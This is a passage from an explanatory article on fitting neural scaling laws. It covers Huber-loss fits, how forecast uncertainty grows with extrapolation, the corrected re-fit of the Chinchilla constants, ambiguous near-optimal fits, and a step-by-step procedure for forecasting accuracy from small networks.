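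Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws in *(Mis)Fitting* and found that researchers very often fit a power law as a straight line through logged values. They generally advise against this because it exaggerates errors at small values. It also fails when the formula has an unknown floor E, since log(y − E) cannot be calculated without E. The usual alternative is to fit the whole formula by comparing the logarithm of each prediction with the logarithm of the measurement.

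Squaring the misses lets one bad run pull the curve a long way. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced this problem with the Huber loss, which for a miss z is

z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise.

The penalty for a miss grows with its square when the miss is small and roughly in proportion to its size when it is large. With δ = 0.001, the value used in the fit, the switch happens at a miss of about 0.1 percent. A 10 percent miss therefore counts about 10 times as much as a 1 percent miss, instead of 100 times as much under squaring.

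No direct formula gives the constants that minimise this total, so a computer has to search for them. A local search starts from a guess and adjusts the constants to lower the total until no small step helps. It may stop there even though a better set of constants exists further away, so Hoffmann and colleagues ran the search from 4,500 starting combinations and kept the best result.

### How forecast error grows with distance

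For a straight line fitted to n measurements whose scatter has variance σ², the textbook variance of the line's height at a new point x* is

σ² × (1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Sxx),

where Sxx is the sum of squared distances from the average x̄. The bracket is the leverage formula applied to the new point. Its first term is the uncertainty in the line's overall height. The second is the uncertainty in its slope, which matters more the farther x* lies from the centre. A forecast for one new network also has to allow for that network's own scatter, which adds another σ².

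On a base-10 logarithmic axis, the ScaleCNN sizes have x̄ = 5.62, or about 420,000 parameters, and Sxx = 4.33.

| Size of the new network | Standard error of the line |
|---|---|
| 420,000 (the centre) | 0.35σ |
| 4.7 million (the largest tested) | 0.62σ |
| 47 million | 1.05σ |
| 474 million | 1.51σ |
| 4.7 billion | 1.98σ |

The calculation of this widening assumes that the true relation is a straight line on the chosen axes. Under that assumption, if σ were 1 percent of the error rate, a forecast a thousand times beyond the data would be uncertain by only about 2 percent. For ScaleCNN's plain power law, the calculation gives a 95 percent interval of 85 to 91 percent accuracy at 474 million parameters. But the fit with a 20 percent floor, which matches the data about ten times as closely, predicts 79.2 percent, far below that interval.

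In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and two co-authors trace how an error in one measurement affects the forecast. A line's forecast is a weighted sum of the measurements, and the weight of the measurement at x_j is

h_j = 1/n + (x* − x̄)(x_j − x̄) / Sxx.

The researchers fitted language models with about 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters and tested their forecasts at 268 million, three doublings further. A straight line through those four sizes gives their losses weights of −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6 in the forecast. The squares of these weights add up to the bracket in the variance formula. A loss measured 1 percent too high at 34 million parameters raises the forecast by 1.6 percent, while the same error at 8 million lowers it by 0.2 percent. For a forecast ten doublings beyond the data, the weights on the smallest and largest models would be −3.2 and 3.7.

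Badly tuned small networks are a particular problem because points at the small end have negative weight in the forecast. Their losses are too high, which steepens the line and makes the forecast too optimistic. Small networks were also the hardest to tune. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 percent of randomly chosen training settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. No scaling law was visible with 4 combinations of settings per size. With 64 it was visible but imprecise, and the fit was accurate only with 256.

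They estimate that the error left after M random trials shrinks as M^(−2/γ), where γ is the number of settings that effectively matter. Halving the error takes four times as many trials when γ = 4 but only 1.4 times as many when γ = 1, the value that larger networks approached. They propose dividing trials among sizes based on this formula, the weights and the compute each run needs, but have not yet tested the plan.

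An unknown floor makes long forecasts even less certain. When the researchers fitted separate samples of runs at the same four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but had very different floors. This uncertainty affected a comparison of two Transformer designs that place their normalisation layers differently. One design scaled better over the tested range. With a separate floor for each design, the other appeared to overtake it at larger sizes, but with a shared floor it never did.

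### What went wrong in the Chinchilla fit

Small fitting errors can go unnoticed in a very influential paper. *Chinchilla Scaling*, by Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI, re-fitted the three-term formula of Hoffmann and colleagues. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 training runs from a published chart, reading each network's size and compute from a dot's position and its loss from the dot's colour. These losses were precise to about 0.01. They left out five runs that had very few tokens per parameter and unusually high losses.

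| Constant | Original, unrounded | Re-fitted | Standard error of the new value |
|---|---|---|---|
| E, the floor | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A, for parameters | 406.4 | 482.0 | 125 |
| α, for parameters | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
| B, for tokens | 410.7 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β, for tokens | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Exponent of best N against C | 0.454 | 0.513 | 0.02 |

The standard errors come from bootstrapping. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, and refitted the formula. They did this 4,000 times and measured how much the constants varied.

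They found two faults in the original. The paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens. The search had also stopped before reaching the best constants, because Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber losses over all runs instead of adding them up. This made each improvement hundreds of times smaller, so the search ended too early. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, confirmed this explanation.

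The early stopping also made the reported uncertainty far too small. The constants hardly moved from their starting values during bootstrapping, so the paper reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent of the best N. The new 80 percent interval is about 50 times as wide. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that an interval as narrow as the original would have required about 600,000 training runs, and the study probably used fewer than 500.

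The two sets of constants give almost the same loss in the middle of the data. For a network of 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, both give 2.53. At Chinchilla's size and token count, the original constants give 1.92 and the new ones 1.97. With a thousand times as many parameters and tokens as Chinchilla, they give 1.72 and 1.83, and the gap keeps growing towards the difference between the floors.

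The original constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. The new constants imply about 20, which matches Chinchilla and the original study's other two methods. For budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more, however, the new fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Restoring the five excluded runs changed B to 12,530 (standard error 61,650), but the exponent of the best N stayed at 0.51. A fit can leave a single constant almost undetermined and still determine a combination of constants fairly well.

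A blog post, also called *Chinchilla Scaling*, reported that Besiroglu and colleagues had made errors in extracting the data from the chart for their re-fit. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) later altered the original analysis in various ways and found that the original advice on dividing compute between parameters and tokens still held. That advice has therefore proved more robust than the published constants, which researchers have often reused in other calculations.

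### Equally good fits with different forecasts

Even when the search for the best fit runs to completion, it can leave more than one plausible forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) generated ten artificial losses for training budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ operations and added 2 percent random noise. They fitted a power law above a floor and found two solutions whose fitting losses (the total penalty that the search minimises) differed by less than 0.12 percent. Both were within 1 percent of the lowest possible fitting loss. At 3 × 10²³ operations, 300 times the largest budget in the data, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

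They also examined four published sets of language-model runs: 123 from the Chinchilla study, 133 from Meta's Llama 3, 81 from an open project called Delphi and 149 from Apple. They fitted the three-term formula to each set with the standard procedure, using 3,125 starting points. They then looked for other constants that fitted the data at least as well, and compared the highest and lowest forecasts at 300 times the largest training budget, with 20 tokens per parameter. The compute needed for a given loss differed between the two forecasts by a factor of 14 in the most consistent set and 146 in the least consistent.

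Part of this spread arises because the standard procedure did not find the best fit. Its fitting loss was between 2 and 180 percent above the minimum, so some of the alternatives fit the data better. More starting points usually helped, but for Llama 3 a search from 32 points found a better fit than one from 3,125. Better searching would not remove all the disagreement, because both fits in the artificial example were almost optimal and still disagreed.

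Mlodozeniec and Frei use branch and bound to find the full range of near-best fits. They first rewrite each power-law term as C × r^s, where C is the term's value at the smallest size in the data, r is e^(−α), and s is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the current size to the smallest. Raising C, r or the floor E then never lowers a prediction at any size in the data.

The method divides the possible values of these constants into boxes. Suppose one box has E from 1.5 to 1.6, C from 0.8 to 1.0 and r from 0.6 to 0.7. At s = 1, predictions in this box run from 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.98 to 1.6 + 1.0 × 0.7 = 2.30. If the measured loss is 2.50, every curve in the box misses it by at least 0.20. Combining these minimum misses over all the measurements gives a lower limit on the box's fitting loss. If that limit is higher than the fitting loss of the best curve found so far, the method discards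 the box. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and checks each half.

The search ends when no remaining box could contain a fit that improves on the best one found by more than a chosen tolerance. To find the highest forecast among near-best fits, the program keeps every box that might contain such a fit and repeatedly splits the one with the highest possible forecast. It stops when every fit in that box is within the tolerance, allowing for a small margin. A matching search finds the lowest forecast. In the artificial example, every fit within 1 percent of the best predicts a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at 3 × 10²³ operations.

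The true loss at the forecast point is about 0.045, less than half the lower bound of that range. It comes from the formula Mlodozeniec and Frei used to generate the data, a power law with no floor whose exponent changes from 0.47 to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations. A power law with a floor can describe this flattening only as an approach to the floor, so all its near-best fits level off too early. The range is guaranteed to include every near-best forecast from the chosen formula, but not the true loss if that formula is wrong.

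It also applies only within the range of constants searched, and it takes the measured losses as given, although another random seed would have produced slightly different ones. Each bound for the three-constant formula took less than a minute to compute, but bounds for the five-constant formula at the necessary precision required more computation than the researchers had available. The 14- to 146-fold differences therefore come from local searches, and the full range of equally good fits is at least that wide.

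### Good forecasts of loss, poor forecasts of size

A formula that forecasts loss well may still be a poor guide to the best network size. *ScAn-Bench* (2026) compares fitting methods on language models and on models that match images with text. Training enough networks would take too much compute, so the researchers trained about 1,000 of each kind and built a program that estimates the results of other runs. They fitted each method to data up to a fixed compute budget, used it to forecast results at 20 times that budget, and repeated the experiment with 10 random seeds.

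The three-term formula generally predicted the loss better than a plain power law in compute across the different ways of choosing training runs. For predicting the best network size, a power law fitted directly to the best sizes at smaller budgets was more reliable, provided the runs covered a range of sizes systematically. When the runs were chosen randomly, the three-term formula also predicted the best size more reliably.

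The explanation lies in how the three-term formula gives the best size:

N = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)).

The calculated optimal model size depends on the ratio of A to B and on both exponents. Different values of these constants can give nearly the same losses, as the two Chinchilla fits did, but imply quite different sizes. A second problem for the image-and-text models was that the estimate C ≈ 6ND did not hold.

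These results are somewhat uncertain because the "correct" answers are themselves estimates. On held-out language-model runs, the estimating program's typical error was 0.27. The largest language models had about 1 billion parameters. The ranking of methods sometimes differed between the two kinds of model.

### Choices that papers do not report

Readers often cannot tell which fitting choices produced a published curve. Li and colleagues counted how many of the 51 papers they examined reported the basic details.

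| Information | Papers that give it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| A scaling law with numbers | 45 |
| The training set-up | 40 |
| Definitions of the variables | 36 |
| How the networks were evaluated | 29 |
| How the curve was fitted | 28 |
| Analysis code | 19 |
| Scores or saved networks | 17 |

Most of the 51 papers did not meaningfully test their law, and only 13 trained a network with more than 2 billion parameters. Of the papers that stated the number of data points, most used fewer than 50.

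To see how much these choices matter, Li and colleagues fitted the three-term formula repeatedly to their own networks of 12 million to 1 billion parameters, the reconstructed Chinchilla data and the runs of Porian and colleagues. When they started the search from the published Chinchilla constants, it returned almost the same constants, although a search from the full grid of starting values found a better fit. Dropping all networks above about 100 million parameters greatly changed the predicted ratio of tokens to parameters.

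The range of token-to-parameter ratios in the data also affected the predicted best ratio. For large budgets, fitting only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter gave a best ratio below 18, while fitting only runs with at least 22 gave one above 22. A study that tests only a narrow range around an expected answer is therefore likely to confirm it.

A low fitting loss also did not prove that the data were good. Among several ways of choosing the learning rate, using one fixed rate for every network gave the lowest fitting loss, even though that rate was best only for the largest network. Badly tuned networks can lie on a smooth curve, but that curve does not show the best achievable loss.

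Li and colleagues also tried the joint formula of Kaplan and colleagues, but it always gave 1 as the best number of training examples. Li and colleagues' paper prints the formula with both fractions upside down. In that form, parameters and data can substitute for each other, so the best split puts everything into one of them. If their code used the same form, that would explain the result.

Li and colleagues found that leaving embeddings out of the parameter count N changed the law substantially for one set of runs, while *Small-Scale Experiments* tested six ways of counting parameters and found reasonable scaling laws with all of them. The two results are compatible because each definition may give a smooth curve in its own units but lead to a different conclusion about the best model size.

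### A procedure for fitting accuracy against size

The following steps are for someone who wants to predict the accuracy of a larger network from smaller ones.

1. Use one family of networks and keep the data and training method the same. Mixing designs can hide or reverse the effect of size. Write down how N is counted, and for language models whether it includes embeddings. Space the sizes evenly on a logarithmic axis over as wide a range as possible, with enough intermediate sizes to reveal a bend.

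2. Tune the training settings separately at each size, and put the most effort into the smallest networks, which are both sensitive and cheap to train. If data grows in step with N, a run with 1 billion parameters costs as much as about 1,000 runs with 34 million. Porian and colleagues traced part of the disagreement between the two best-known language-model studies to settings that needed to change with size.

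3. Train several random seeds at every size, especially at the two ends of the range, where errors affect the forecast most. The spread between seeds shows how closely a correct formula ought to fit.

4. Fit several formulas. For error rates, these should include a plain power law, a power law above a floor and, if there are enough sizes, a broken power law. If the smallest networks are close to guessing, add a guessing plateau or leave those networks out. Start each search from many points, check that it has finished, and keep the unrounded constants.

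5. Plot the residuals against size for every formula, and do not rely on R². In *Skaling*, the three-term formula and its rival had R² values of 0.995 and 0.998, but their errors at larger values of N differed threefold.

6. Hold out the largest networks, fit the rest and compare the forecasts with the measurements. Holding out only the largest ScaleCNN network is a weak test, because it is just 1.8 times as large as the next one. Fitting the five smallest leaves a sevenfold gap. The plain power law then predicts 80.1 percent for the largest network, and a power law with its best-fitting floor, about 19 percent, predicts 75.7. The measured accuracy is 75.3.

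7. Fit the surviving formulas to all the data and report the range of their forecasts, including fits that are only slightly worse than the best. For ScaleCNN, floors of 18 to 21 percent give 77.5 to 79.0 percent accuracy at 47 million parameters. Eight networks cannot rule out a shallow slope in place of a floor. If the error kept falling at the rate measured between the two largest networks, accuracy would reach 80.5 percent, so a reasonable range is about 77 to 81 percent. At 474 million parameters, the same reasoning gives 78 to 85 percent.
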